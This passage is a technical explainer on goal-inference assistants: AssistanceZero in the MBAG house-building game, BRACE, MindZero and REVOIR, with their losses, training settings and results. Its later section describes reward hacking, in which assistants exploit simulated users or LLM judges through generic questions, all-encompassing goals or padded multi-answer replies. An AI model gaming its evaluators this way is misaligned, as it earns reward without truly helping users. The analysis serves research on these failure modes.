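Here $h'$ is the history after the step. With the per-location belief, the sum depends only on the probabilities at the locations where the players act.

Because $h'$ includes a randomly sampled human action, the reward estimate is noisy. Suppose the assistant places stone in the wall at the same moment the person places her first block. If the planner samples stone for her, the updated belief makes the assistant's block look right and the estimated reward is nearly +1, but if it samples wood, the estimate is nearly −1. The average is 0, which is correct, but after ten simulations the estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.3.

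In MBAG, the reward is the sum of a part for the person's action, $R^H$, and a part for the assistant's, $R^R$, at least when they act on different blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues use the updated belief for her part and the old belief for the assistant's:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R^H(s,a^H;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h') + \sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)$$

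The assistant's stone block now has an estimated reward of 0 in every simulation, whatever the planner samples for the person.

For an exact posterior, the two formulas agree on average. Only the person's action is evidence about the goal, and the possible updates balance out:

$$\sum_{a^H} p(a^H \mid h)\, b(\theta \mid h, a^H) = b(\theta \mid h)$$

The current belief is the average of the beliefs that could follow it, weighted by how probable each human action is. If the assistant is 50% sure of stone now, it must expect to be 50% sure on average after the person's next move. Averaging $R^R$ over the updated beliefs therefore gives the same result as averaging it over the current one. The person's part doesn't simplify this way, because she chooses her action knowing the goal.

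With a learned belief, the average of the possible updated beliefs may differ from the current belief. Suppose the head gives stone a 50% probability now, 90% if the person places stone and 30% if she places wood, and she is equally likely to place either. The updated beliefs average 60%, so the direct formula gives the assistant's stone block an average reward of +0.2, while the other formula gives 0. Training makes each prediction more accurate, which should shrink such gaps, but no term in the loss penalizes them directly.

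### Updating the belief without Bayes' rule

Inside the search tree, AssistanceZero updates its belief about the goal by running its network again on the imagined history. It never applies Bayes' rule, either there or in the real game, which saves a lot of computation. A planner that used Bayes' rule would need the probability of the imagined action under every candidate house. The human model takes the blueprint as an input, so even with just 200 candidate houses, the planner would have to run the model 200 times for each imagined step. If the human model were a piKL builder, each run would require a tree search. AssistanceZero runs its network only once per imagined step because the network learned to infer the goal during training.

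The drawback is that the simulated person's actions are only as consistent as the network's predictions. A planner with a list of candidate houses could pick one at the start of a simulation and have the simulated person build that house throughout. AssistanceZero instead samples each human action from a new prediction. If the network updates its predictions properly, the result is the same, because a person who has just placed stone will almost always place stone again. If it doesn't, the planner may simulate someone who alternates between stone and wood, which nobody in the training games would do.

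The assistant's own actions could also distort the belief. They cancel out under Bayes' rule, but the network receives them as part of the history. In the training games, the assistant's blocks tend to match the blueprint, because a competent assistant mostly places blocks where the evidence supports them. A network that remembered all the evidence would learn nothing more from these blocks, but one with an imperfect memory might treat a stone block placed by the assistant as a sign that there had been a good reason to place it. Inside the search tree, this reasoning would be circular, because imagining a stone block would make stone look more likely to be right.

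Scoring the assistant's action with the old belief removes the most direct form of this error, but the error could still inflate the value of the new node and the rewards for later actions. A researcher could test for it by giving the network pairs of histories that differ only in the assistant's last action and checking that it predicts the same blueprint for both.

### The loss

Training adjusts all four heads and the shared body to reduce a single loss, averaged over the $n$ steps of a sample:

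$$\begin{aligned} L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[ &w_1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t \,\|\, \pi^\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + w_2\big(G_t - \hat V^\phi(h_t)\big)^2 + w_3 \ln\frac{1}{\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t)} \\ &+ w_4\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t\big) + w_5 \ln\frac{1}{\hat p^\phi(a^H_t \mid h_t)} \Big] \end{aligned}$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the game, and $\hat p_t$ is the belief the head output when the assistant originally played that step. The table lists the five terms in order, with their weights $w_1$ to $w_5$.

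| Term | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | Moves the policy head towards the action probabilities from the search |
| Value | 0.01 | Moves the value head towards the reward the players went on to earn |
| Goal | 3 | Raises the probability of the true blueprint |
| Previous prediction | 0, rising steadily to 30 | Holds the goal belief near the head's earlier prediction |
| Human action | 1 | Raises the probability of what the simulated person did |

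The value term probably needs a low weight because its errors are squared and returns can be large. With two players who each earn at most 1 point per step, the discounted return can approach 40.

The goal term turns the head's output into a probability. Suppose the same history occurs in four training games, and a certain block is stone in three of the blueprints and wood in the fourth. If the head gives stone a probability $p$, its average loss for that block is $-\tfrac{3}{4}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.75$. Perfect training would therefore make the head match the exact posterior. In practice, a long history almost never occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

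The goal belief influences the policy head indirectly, by changing the estimated rewards in the search that the policy head learns to imitate. No loss term compares the policy head with the goal belief. The value head learns from the real reward, which the game computes from the true blueprint, so it can improve even when the goal-prediction head is wrong.

### The training run

In each training iteration, the assistant plays 64 more steps in each of 256 parallel games, using the search to choose every action. The games then pause while the network trains on samples from the replay buffer, and continue with the updated network. Over 500 iterations, this comes to 8.2 million steps, enough for about 5,500 games of the maximum length. With 100 simulations per step, the planner simulates about 820 million new histories.

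| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parallel games | 256 |
| Steps per game in each iteration | 64 |
| Iterations | 500 |
| Replay buffer | 262,144 steps |
| Steps sampled from the buffer per iteration | 65,536 |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Passes over each sample | 1 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 |
| Gradient clipping | 10 |
| Dropout | 0 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 |
| Simulations per action | 100 in training, 20 in evaluation |
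| Search constant $c$ | 1 |

This amount of play is practical because Laidlaw and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. They keep each 64-step fragment intact in the buffer because the LSTM needs consecutive steps to learn what to remember. They also vary where the simulated person starts and how long the first game in each environment lasts. If the first games were all the same length, all 256 games would be at the same stage at once, and the network would train only on foundations in one iteration and only on roofs in another.

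A discount factor of 0.95 makes the assistant fairly short-sighted. In a game of up to 1,500 steps, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 50 steps away counts about 8% as much. Waiting one turn for information reduces the value of all the players' later rewards by about 5%, so the assistant has a reason to ask or wait only when the answer will be useful soon.

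Anyone reimplementing the method has to decide how to account for rewards after a fragment ends and how long to train. The loss formula adds up rewards until the end of the game, but a fragment ends after 64 steps. MuZero handles long games by adding up a fixed number of rewards and using the search's value estimate for the rest, and the same approach would work here. The paper gives 500 training iterations, but the instructions for the released code load an assistant from a checkpoint numbered 2,000. Either the released assistant trained for longer or the checkpoint numbers count something else.

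Evaluation uses 20 simulations because a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, can run roughly that many in real time alongside Minecraft. With one simulation, the released program samples directly from the policy head.

Both numbers are small compared with MBAG's thousands of actions, but a search doesn't have to try every action to be useful for training. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man well with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. More simulations improved the results significantly.

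### Overfitting to recent houses, and the need for memory

The training settings may explain why the goal-prediction head overfitted to recent houses. The replay buffer holds 1,024 steps from each parallel game, less than one full game, so it contains only around 430 houses at any time. The network trains on each step about four times on average. It can reduce its loss by learning to recognise those houses from their first few blocks, which doesn't help it predict new ones.

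The previous-prediction term counteracts this by penalizing the head for moving away from the belief it gave during play, before it had trained on that fragment. Suppose the head gave stone 60% at some location, and stone was correct. If the network could fit that one location freely, the goal term alone would push the probability to 100%. With a penalty weight of 3, the probability would stop at about 83%, and with the final weight of 30, at about 64%.

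The penalty's weight starts at zero, presumably because the first predictions are too poor to be worth preserving. Neither term changes a head that already gives the exact posterior, so the penalty doesn't rule out the right answer. But the penalty slows the head's approach to that answer and can preserve old mistakes.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty and the LSTM by removing each in turn:

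| Version | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AssistanceZero | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| Without the penalty | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |
| Without the LSTM | 69.0% ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |

There is some evidence that the penalty helps, but it is weak. The assistant built 7.1 percentage points more of the house with the penalty, but the two intervals overlap. If the results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.9 points, so the improvement is barely larger than its uncertainty. The intervals also seem to reflect variation between test games. Training the same version again could produce a different assistant, which would add uncertainty.

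Without the LSTM, the assistant didn't help. Its share was negative, meaning it did slightly more damage than good, though the interval includes zero. Laidlaw and colleagues expected memory to matter because the problem is a POMDP, but the size of the effect is still striking. Even without memory, the network's input includes every block and who last changed each location. It doesn't include the order of those changes, which block the person removed before leaving a space empty, or where she walked without building. The experiment doesn't show whether this missing information is essential to helping in MBAG or the network needs memory for some other reason, such as combining evidence over several steps.

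### Where the method comes from

The tree of histories comes from POMCP, the algorithm in Silver and Veness (2010), *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP starts each simulation from one of the sampled states in its belief, and keeps the states that produce the observation the agent receives. Silver and Veness proved that the search converges to the best policy if the belief is correct, and their program could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. The proof doesn't apply to AssistanceZero because its belief is a learned estimate, and 20 simulations would be far from convergence even with a correct belief.

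*BetaZero* (2023) applies AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to POMDPs, but assumes that the designer has models of the transitions, rewards and observations. It notes that an agent that isn't given a belief model needs to learn one. AssistanceZero's designers do have a model of the human, but using it to update a belief over $10^{400}$ possible houses would take too much computation.

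MuZero replaces more of the simulator than AssistanceZero does. It learns to predict rewards, values and good actions from an internal state that need not correspond to anything in the real game. This state could contain a belief about a hidden goal, but designers could not read that belief from it. MuZero also models each action as having only one possible outcome, whereas an assistant has to plan for several possible human responses. Keeping the real simulator and adding a labelled output for the goal therefore suits a hybrid agent better.

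The most similar method is learned belief search, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues developed for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own (*Learned Belief Search*, 2021). They trained a network on simulated games to predict a player's hidden hand, then planned using hands sampled from its predictions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, presents this as an alternative to the kind of sampled belief that POMCP uses.

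Hanabi is small enough that Hu and colleagues could compute the exact belief and measure how many points they lost by using a learned one instead. Their starting policy averaged 24.08 out of 25. Search with the exact belief raised this to 24.52, and search with the learned belief raised it to 24.48 in less than a quarter of the time. When each player held seven cards instead of five, the exact method ran out of memory, while the learned one still raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

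These results are encouraging for AssistanceZero, but in the same experiments the learned belief was accurate only while the partner followed the policy the belief was trained on. When both players used search, each departed from the policy that the other's belief assumed, and the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. This problem is larger for an assistant, because its users don't behave exactly like the simulated builder and may change how they build once they see what the assistant does.

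The other weakness appeared when the simulations ran to the end of the game. Scores were slightly lower than when the simulations stopped after 16 steps and the rest was estimated, although running to the end should have been more accurate. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer simulations reached situations that were rare in training, where the belief was unreliable. The belief model failed completely in 0.1% of games with full-length simulations and 0.0083% with shorter ones. They suggested retraining the belief on games played with search, and AssistanceZero does this throughout training. This trains the belief on the actions the assistant takes, but not on all the actions it considers and rejects.

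Hu and colleagues avoided overfitting in Hanabi by generating new games continuously. AssistanceZero also plays new games continuously but still overfits, probably because MBAG reuses a limited set of houses, while every shuffle of the cards in Hanabi creates a new hidden state. More houses might therefore help more than a stronger penalty.

In Hanabi, the gap between the learned and exact beliefs widened later in the game. Researchers could check for the same pattern in a reduced version of MBAG with a few hundred listed houses and a behaviour-cloned builder, since nobody can compute the exact belief over all of MBAG's possible houses.

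## Other ways to connect a goal belief to action

AssistanceZero's tree search uses the goal belief to compute simulated rewards, but the policy and value heads can influence the same decision without using the belief. Four systems published in 2026 instead use a separate goal belief to set how strongly to help, choose one goal to help with, weight a planner's values, or decide whether to ask a question.

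### Setting how much to help

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may need only a small push in the right direction. Roboticists call this kind of joint control shared autonomy. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, present BRACE, a system that learns how hard to push. At each step, the device carries out a blend of two actions:

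$$a = (1-\gamma)\,a^H + \gamma\,a^E$$

Here $a^H$ is the person's input and $a^E$ comes from an expert policy that can already reach goals and avoid obstacles. The blend $\gamma$ runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (the expert has full control).

The first of BRACE's two modules uses Bayes' rule to compute a belief over a short list of targets. It models people as steering roughly towards their target, so an input becomes exponentially less likely as its direction and size depart from the ideal. Farhadi and colleagues fitted this model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known targets. On 194 other movements, the module identified the right target 75% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91% after half.

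The second module is an actor-critic network, which resembles AssistanceZero's policy and value heads. The actor chooses only $\gamma$, and the critic estimates future reward. The network receives the whole belief, the state and information about nearby obstacles, and learns by PPO. The direction comes from the expert, whose own reward counts progress towards the nearest goal.

Using the whole belief matters when different goals need different amounts of help. Suppose one target has a probability of 55% and needs $\gamma = 0.9$, the other has a probability of 45% and needs $\gamma = 0.1$, and the loss is the squared distance from the right value. A policy that considers only the likelier target chooses 0.9 and has an expected loss of 0.29, while one that uses both probabilities chooses 0.54 and has an expected loss of 0.16.

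Farhadi and colleagues asked twelve people to move a cursor past obstacles to a target. The participants succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 92.5% with an assistant that intervenes only when it rates its own action above the person's, 86.8% when they set $\gamma$ themselves, and 72.1% without help. With BRACE, $\gamma$ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the target became clear. In a simulated robot-arm task with three similar-looking bins and a simulated user, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 68% for the selectively intervening assistant.

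### When reward changes the belief

Unlike AssistanceZero's goal-prediction head, BRACE's belief also learns from the task's reward. The first module starts with supervised training on known targets. During joint training, Farhadi and colleagues add REINFORCE, a method that makes outputs more likely when high returns follow them. REINFORCE doesn't need the derivative of the return with respect to the belief, so "end-to-end gradient flow" here means a noisy gradient estimate rather than ordinary backpropagation. As training proceeds, the REINFORCE signal gets more weight and the supervised loss gets less.

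This joint training seems to help a great deal. BRACE succeeded in 81.5% of trials with the pretrained belief frozen, in 90.7% when joint training started from scratch, and in up to 94.9% when it started from a pretrained belief.

Another of the paper's tests makes that comparison hard to interpret. When Farhadi and colleagues replaced the belief with a uniform distribution, success fell by 7.4% and the average time rose to 3.96 seconds, compared with 4.13 seconds for the frozen belief. If both tests used the same task, as the matching times for the full system suggest, then the assistant was slower with an accurate belief than with an uninformative one. A policy can always learn to ignore an input, so something else probably slowed the frozen version, and the gain from joint training may be smaller than it looks.

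Farhadi and colleagues explain the gain differently. They observed that a well-calibrated belief could still make the controller back off in narrow passages, where it should have helped more. In their account, joint training reshapes the probabilities until the controller acts at the right times. But the controller also receives the obstacles as input, so it could learn to help in narrow passages without any change to the belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the state and an accurate belief are enough for optimal play. If a distorted belief works better, it is compensating for a weak policy or a wrong model of the human.

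The reward also favours overconfidence. One of its terms is $2\ln p$, where $p$ is the stated probability of the true goal. On its own, this term is highest on average when the belief is accurate. But when the cursor is near the predicted target, the reward also includes $2.5\,\gamma\,p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability in the belief. Suppose there are two targets, the evidence supports 80% for one of them, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. If the module states a probability $q$ for that target, the expected value of the two terms is

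$$2\,(0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q)) + 2q$$

This is highest at $q = \sqrt{0.8}$, or about 89%. The supervised loss pulls the belief back towards 80%, but its weight falls as training continues.

BRACE's interface highlights the target with the highest probability in the belief, so users see part of the belief. A designer who wants the probabilities to stay meaningful should measure calibration again after joint training, or train the belief only on the true goals and let reward change only the policy.

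### Proposing goals during the task

BRACE needs its list of targets in advance. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, remove that requirement for a robot arm that does kitchen tasks. Their belief is a set of weighted particles, each a short description of a goal, such as opening the oven. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and a list of goals that the person has completed or rejected, and proposes many possible next goals. The system merges proposals that mean the same thing, drops any that came up only once, and gives the others starting weights in proportion to how often they came up.
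2. As the person moves the joystick, the system compares her input with the motion that would serve each goal. Goals whose motions match her input gain weight.
3. If one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot starts helping with it, at a blend of 0.1. The person's input still makes up 90% of the motion.

The system stops collecting proposals when it estimates a 95% chance that the next one would repeat a goal it has already seen. It calculates this chance as $1 - f_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ is the number of goals proposed only once. For example, it would stop after 40 proposals if two goals had been proposed only once.

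In the second step, the likelihood of an input is proportional to $e^{\beta(\cos + 1)}$, where $\cos$ measures how closely the input's direction matches the motion for the goal. Suppose two goals each start at 50% probability, $\beta$ is 1, and the person pushes exactly along the motion for the first goal and at right angles to that for the second. The first goal's probability rises to 73% after one update and 88% after two.

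The system runs this update at every control step, on inputs averaged over the last second. Successive updates therefore count much of the same joystick movement as new evidence, which can make the weights more extreme than they should be. Fu and colleagues limit this effect by capping each weight at 0.95.

They also allow for a goal that isn't on the list. If the person's input points away from the motion for every candidate goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals. MBAG has no such option when someone wants something unlisted, such as a copper roof. The test could miss an unlisted goal if the person moves in the same direction as they would for a listed one.

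The 0.8 threshold can stop the robot from taking an action that would help with several possible goals. Suppose the robot is holding a sponge, and the person is equally likely to want to clean a plate or a pan beside it. Moving towards the plate and pan would help in both cases, but the robot does nothing because neither goal reaches 80%. AssistanceZero's assistant, by contrast, could dig a foundation before it knew which house the person wanted because it scored the action under all the possible houses. The threshold is easier for a user to understand, however.

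In a study with twelve people, eleven preferred this system to the alternatives, and one preferred to steer without help. Success rates and total times were similar to those when people steered without help, but people spent less time at the controls. The robot had no prepared skills for unfamiliar tasks, so the person steered it through the whole task the first time, and a language model wrote code for the skill based on that example. All participants succeeded by the third attempt, but they repeated these tasks only with this system, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

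### Learning to infer goals without labels

AssistanceZero needs training games with known goals, whereas *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to infer goals from behaviour alone. The model reads what a person has done so far and outputs several possible goals with probabilities. A separate planner then uses this belief to decide how to help.

The training reward compares the stated goals with the person's observed actions. If the model lists goals $g_1, \dots, g_N$ with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$, it receives

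$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\big[\ln P(a_{1:t} \mid g_i, s_{1:t}) + \ln P(g_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \ln q_i$$

The first part rewards placing probability on goals that make the observed actions likely and were plausible to begin with. The last sum is the entropy of the belief, which rewards spreading probability across goals. For a fixed list of distinct goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities match Bayes' rule.

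The table applies this reward to the pane of glass in the cottage-and-tower example. The pane had a likelihood of 0.30 under the cottage and 0.10 under the tower, which raised the probability of the cottage from 50% to 75%.

| Stated belief | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cottage 100% | −1.90 |
| Cottage 75%, tower 25% | −1.61 |
| Cottage 50%, tower 50% | −1.75 |
| Cottage listed twice at 50% each | −1.20 |

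Of the three beliefs that list each goal only once, the correct one scores highest, and nobody had to reveal which house the person wanted. Without the entropy term, the highest-scoring belief would put 100% on the cottage. In the last row, listing the same goal twice increases the entropy without adding an alternative, so the training code has to merge duplicates. Merging is harder when the goals are free text, because a model can paraphrase them.

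Zhang and colleagues train the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same input and makes the better ones more likely. The likelihoods in the reward still come from a model of the human, which is a planner that takes short paths in a grid world and a much larger language model in a simulated apartment. The larger language model also rates how plausible each goal is. MindZero removes the need for labelled goals, but an error in the model of the human still trains it toward the wrong belief.

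In the grid world, the person wants to put two of eight coloured objects side by side. The helper scores each action by its average value over the stated goals:

$$Q(a) = \sum_i p_i\, V(a \mid g_i)$$

Suppose the helper believes there is a 60% chance that the goal is the red and blue objects and a 40% chance that it is the red and green ones. In this invented example, moving towards the blue object is worth 4 if the goal includes blue and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.4. Moving towards the red object is worth 3 under either goal, so the helper moves towards red. A helper that considered only the most likely goal would move towards blue.

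The belief affects the helper's actions more directly here than in AssistanceZero, because no policy head suggests actions. But each value $V(a \mid g_i)$ treats the goal as known, so the formula, like the QMDP approximation, adds no value for actions that would reveal more about the goal. The apartment task uses an existing planner designed for uncertain goals.

Zhang and colleagues measure speedup, the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one. All the general models in the table ran without extended reasoning because the helper has to respond in real time.

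| Source of the goal belief | Speedup, grid world | Speedup, apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (4 billion parameters) before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| The same size of model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash scored zero in the grid world because their predictions kept changing, so the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only MindZero's prompt included the rule that the person always fetches the nearer object first. The grid world also has only 28 possible pairs of objects, few enough for a computer to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

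The apartment is a better test because goals include which objects the person wants, how many and where. The small model did better there than the 235-billion-parameter model that scored its training answers. Keeping alternatives open was clearly important, since the small model's speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% with one hypothesis instead of several, and to 5.2% without the entropy term.

### When a question is worth asking

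None of these three systems can ask the person what she wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which uses a belief about the user's goal to decide whether to ask. The paper defines a conversational assistance game in which $\theta$ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language, and the assistant can send messages as well as act on the world.

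REVOIR uses a language model to propose several intents and score from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. It divides each score by the total to get its belief, a probability for each intent. It then drafts possible questions and simulates how a user with each intent would reply. For each reply, it updates the belief, drafts a new answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user. It asks the best question if the expected benefit to the user, minus a penalty for making them read and reply, is greater than that of acting now.

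One of the paper's test questions is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The user might mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The table uses invented numbers. There is a 60% probability that the user means the 1947 film, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each clarifying exchange or correction subtracts 0.1 from the score.

| Situation | Ask first | Answer at once |
|---|---|---|
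| The first answer ends the conversation | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The user can correct a wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| The user can correct it, but a wrong answer also does 0.2 of damage | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In the second case, the assistant should answer at once, because a correction is needed only when it is wrong. In the third, it should ask. If the assistant asked whenever its uncertainty exceeded a fixed level, it would act the same way in every case, because its belief is the same in all of them.

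Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions by comparing REVOIR with a version that chose questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer improved the final response. With a small language model and the largest word budget, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness, while the other version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495, and a model that saw the correct answer and restated it scored only 0.619. The gains in correctness are therefore modest, and the reduction in questions is the stronger result.

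When users could correct answers, REVOIR was the only method that reduced its total number of questions and corrections. Extended reasoning didn't produce the same behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort above the low setting.

On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, and it asked about one-fifth as many questions. REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without these examples, it satisfied 49.5%.

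The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Its probabilities also come from a crude scale. If one of five intents scores 10 and the others each score 1, the first gets a probability of only 71%, and even strong evidence cannot raise it unless the model scores an alternative below 1. The procedure also does not check whether this probability matches how often users actually have that intent.

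### AssistanceZero's recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025 that designers could train language-model assistants in the same way as the house-building assistant. REVOIR supplies many of the same parts without the training.

| Part of the game | House building | Proposal for language models | REVOIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's actions | Move, place or break blocks | Send messages | Send messages or act on the world |
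| Goal $\theta$ | Blueprint | Task description or hidden test cases | Written intent |
| Human model | Simulated builder | Language model that knows the task | Language model that knows the intent |
| Reward | Correct blocks | Tests passed, or a language model's verdict | A language model's verdict, minus the user's effort |

The game itself carries over easily, since every simulated conversation comes with a known $\theta$.

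The goal-prediction head cannot be reused as it is, because there is no equivalent of the block grid for everything a user might ask for. MindZero and REVOIR suggest using a short, weighted list of complete goals instead. A complete goal also keeps linked requirements together, which the per-location form does not. However, a list of five goals may not include the right one.

The search also takes much more compute with text. AssistanceZero's training simulated about 820 million new histories. If each one needed a 100-token message (about 75 words), the search alone would generate 82 billion tokens. Even at its smallest word budget, REVOIR's much shallower search used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for a standard prompting method.

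Of the two newer systems, MindZero trains the belief but takes its planner as given, while REVOIR plans over messages but relies on an untrained belief. It looks feasible to combine them by training the belief with MindZero's reward and using it in REVOIR's decision rule. If a designer also trained the assistant's messages for reward, the assistant could learn to exploit the simulated user.

### Generic questions and simulated users

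REVOIR's test user has its full intent in its prompt and answers any question that the prompt can settle. Asking "Can you tell me exactly what you mean?" would therefore probably work in almost every conversation. An assistant trained for reward could learn to start with this question every time and never learn to identify what is unclear about a particular request. Real users often leave out a detail because they haven't thought about it, and a generic question does little to bring it to mind. Penalizing each question wouldn't solve this, since one generic question would receive a smaller penalty than three specific ones.

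Other parts of the method can be exploited in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that MindZero could make a person's actions look likely by proposing a goal that included every object in the apartment, so they had a language model rate how plausible each goal was. REVOIR's judge had a similar weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to answer ambiguous questions at length, covering several interpretations at once. For the Santa question, it named actors from five versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than the methods that asked questions, because the judge had no instruction to penalize length.

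No one had trained Gemini against this judge, and training would strengthen any habit that the judge rewards. Hidden test cases are harder to satisfy this way, because a single program can't behave in two incompatible ways. But they cover only tasks with a checkable result, and a language model still has to play the user.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated users less cooperative by having them dismiss a fifth of the assistant's questions and corrections with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". They didn't change the user model inside REVOIR, which was still the most accurate method when the conversation ended with the first answer. This is a useful test of robustness, but an inattentive user still has a complete intent that she could state. A harder test would include users who discover what they want only when they see a draft.

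The evidence on real users is better for physical tasks than for conversation. BRACE learned with simulated users and then helped real ones move a cursor. In MindZero's study, twelve students did four household tasks in the simulated apartment. The average speedup was 19.7%, almost the same as the 19.1% with simulated people. Gemini-3-Flash achieved 23.4%, and Zhang and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. But the published margins of error match the spread across the four tasks, so the test seems to have had only four data points and could easily have missed a real difference. The students also had assigned goals, which removes one of the main differences between real and simulated users.

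For conversation, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged exchanges, imagine themselves as the user and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts agreed with the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. People were satisfied in 74 cases, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed slightly more often. The simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected, so an assistant trained against it would get credit for nearly half of the unsatisfactory answers in this sample.

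## Comparing the design with end-to-end training

A hybrid agent has more parts than an end-to-end policy. Its designer has to label the training games with goals, choose a form for the belief and build a planner. This work is only worth doing if the assistant helps more or is safer. Nearly all the evidence on helpfulness comes from the MBAG experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues.

### Three measures of help

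They average three numbers over many games:

- **House completed** is the percentage of the blueprint that the two players finish.
- **Human actions** is the number of blocks the person places or breaks. Walking doesn't count.
- **Built by the assistant** is the percentage of the house that the assistant contributed. It is negative if the assistant did more damage than good.

A useful assistant reduces the number of actions the person takes without leaving the house less finished. With one of the PPO assistants, the simulated person took 194 actions, compared with 200 alone, but the pair finished only 68.2% of the house, while she finished 70.8% by herself. The third measure shows how much of the work the assistant did, although an assistant could raise it just by getting to the easy blocks before the person does.

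*Assistance Without Interruption* (2026), a benchmark for robots that help people without getting in their way, also measures both effort and success, by counting how many steps the robot saves the person and how often the whole task succeeds. Its simulated person follows a fixed script, whereas the builder in MBAG can respond to what the assistant does, which can help or hurt the results.

### AssistanceZero against PPO

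Laidlaw and colleagues ran each assistant through 1,000 games on houses that were not used in its training, with a behaviour-cloned builder in the role of the person. Each of the last three PPO rows in the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO with memory (LSTM) | 71.6% ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0% ± 0.8 |
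| PPO, memory removed | 72.4% ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 2.2% ± 0.7 |
| PPO, reward only for its own actions | 74.0% ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 3.5% ± 0.7 |
| PPO, extra loss for placing blocks | 74.1% ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2% ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0% ± 1.5 |

AssistanceZero did best on every measure. It built nearly four times as much as the best PPO assistant and saved the person 42 actions instead of 9.

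It also seems to have caused her little extra work. If she built everything the assistant didn't, she built 52.8% of the house and took about 3.0 actions per percentage point, compared with about 2.8 when she worked alone.

### Why PPO struggles

PPO can build well when it sees the blueprint, and it finished 99% of the house within ten minutes that way. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that it fails as an assistant because it has to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

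Suppose the assistant discovers a kind of placement that is right 60% of the time. These placements earn +0.2 on average, but each one earns either +1 or −1, so it takes about 24 of them before the average is even one standard error above zero. The person's successes and mistakes add more noise.

Early in training, the clearest signal is that building lowers reward. An assistant that puts a random solid block where the house needs one picks the right type one time in nine, so its expected reward is about −0.78, compared with 0 for doing nothing. PPO therefore settles on building little or nothing, and an assistant that doesn't build gets no more evidence about when building earns reward. Some of the PPO assistants only wandered, and others kept placing and breaking the same block.

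Two changes helped a little. The first was to reward the assistant only for its own placing and breaking, which removes the noise that the person's actions add to the reward. The second was the block-placing loss, which compares the type of block the assistant placed with the type in the blueprint, so the assistant gets some useful feedback even when it chose the wrong type. The weight on this loss falls to zero over the first 2 million steps.

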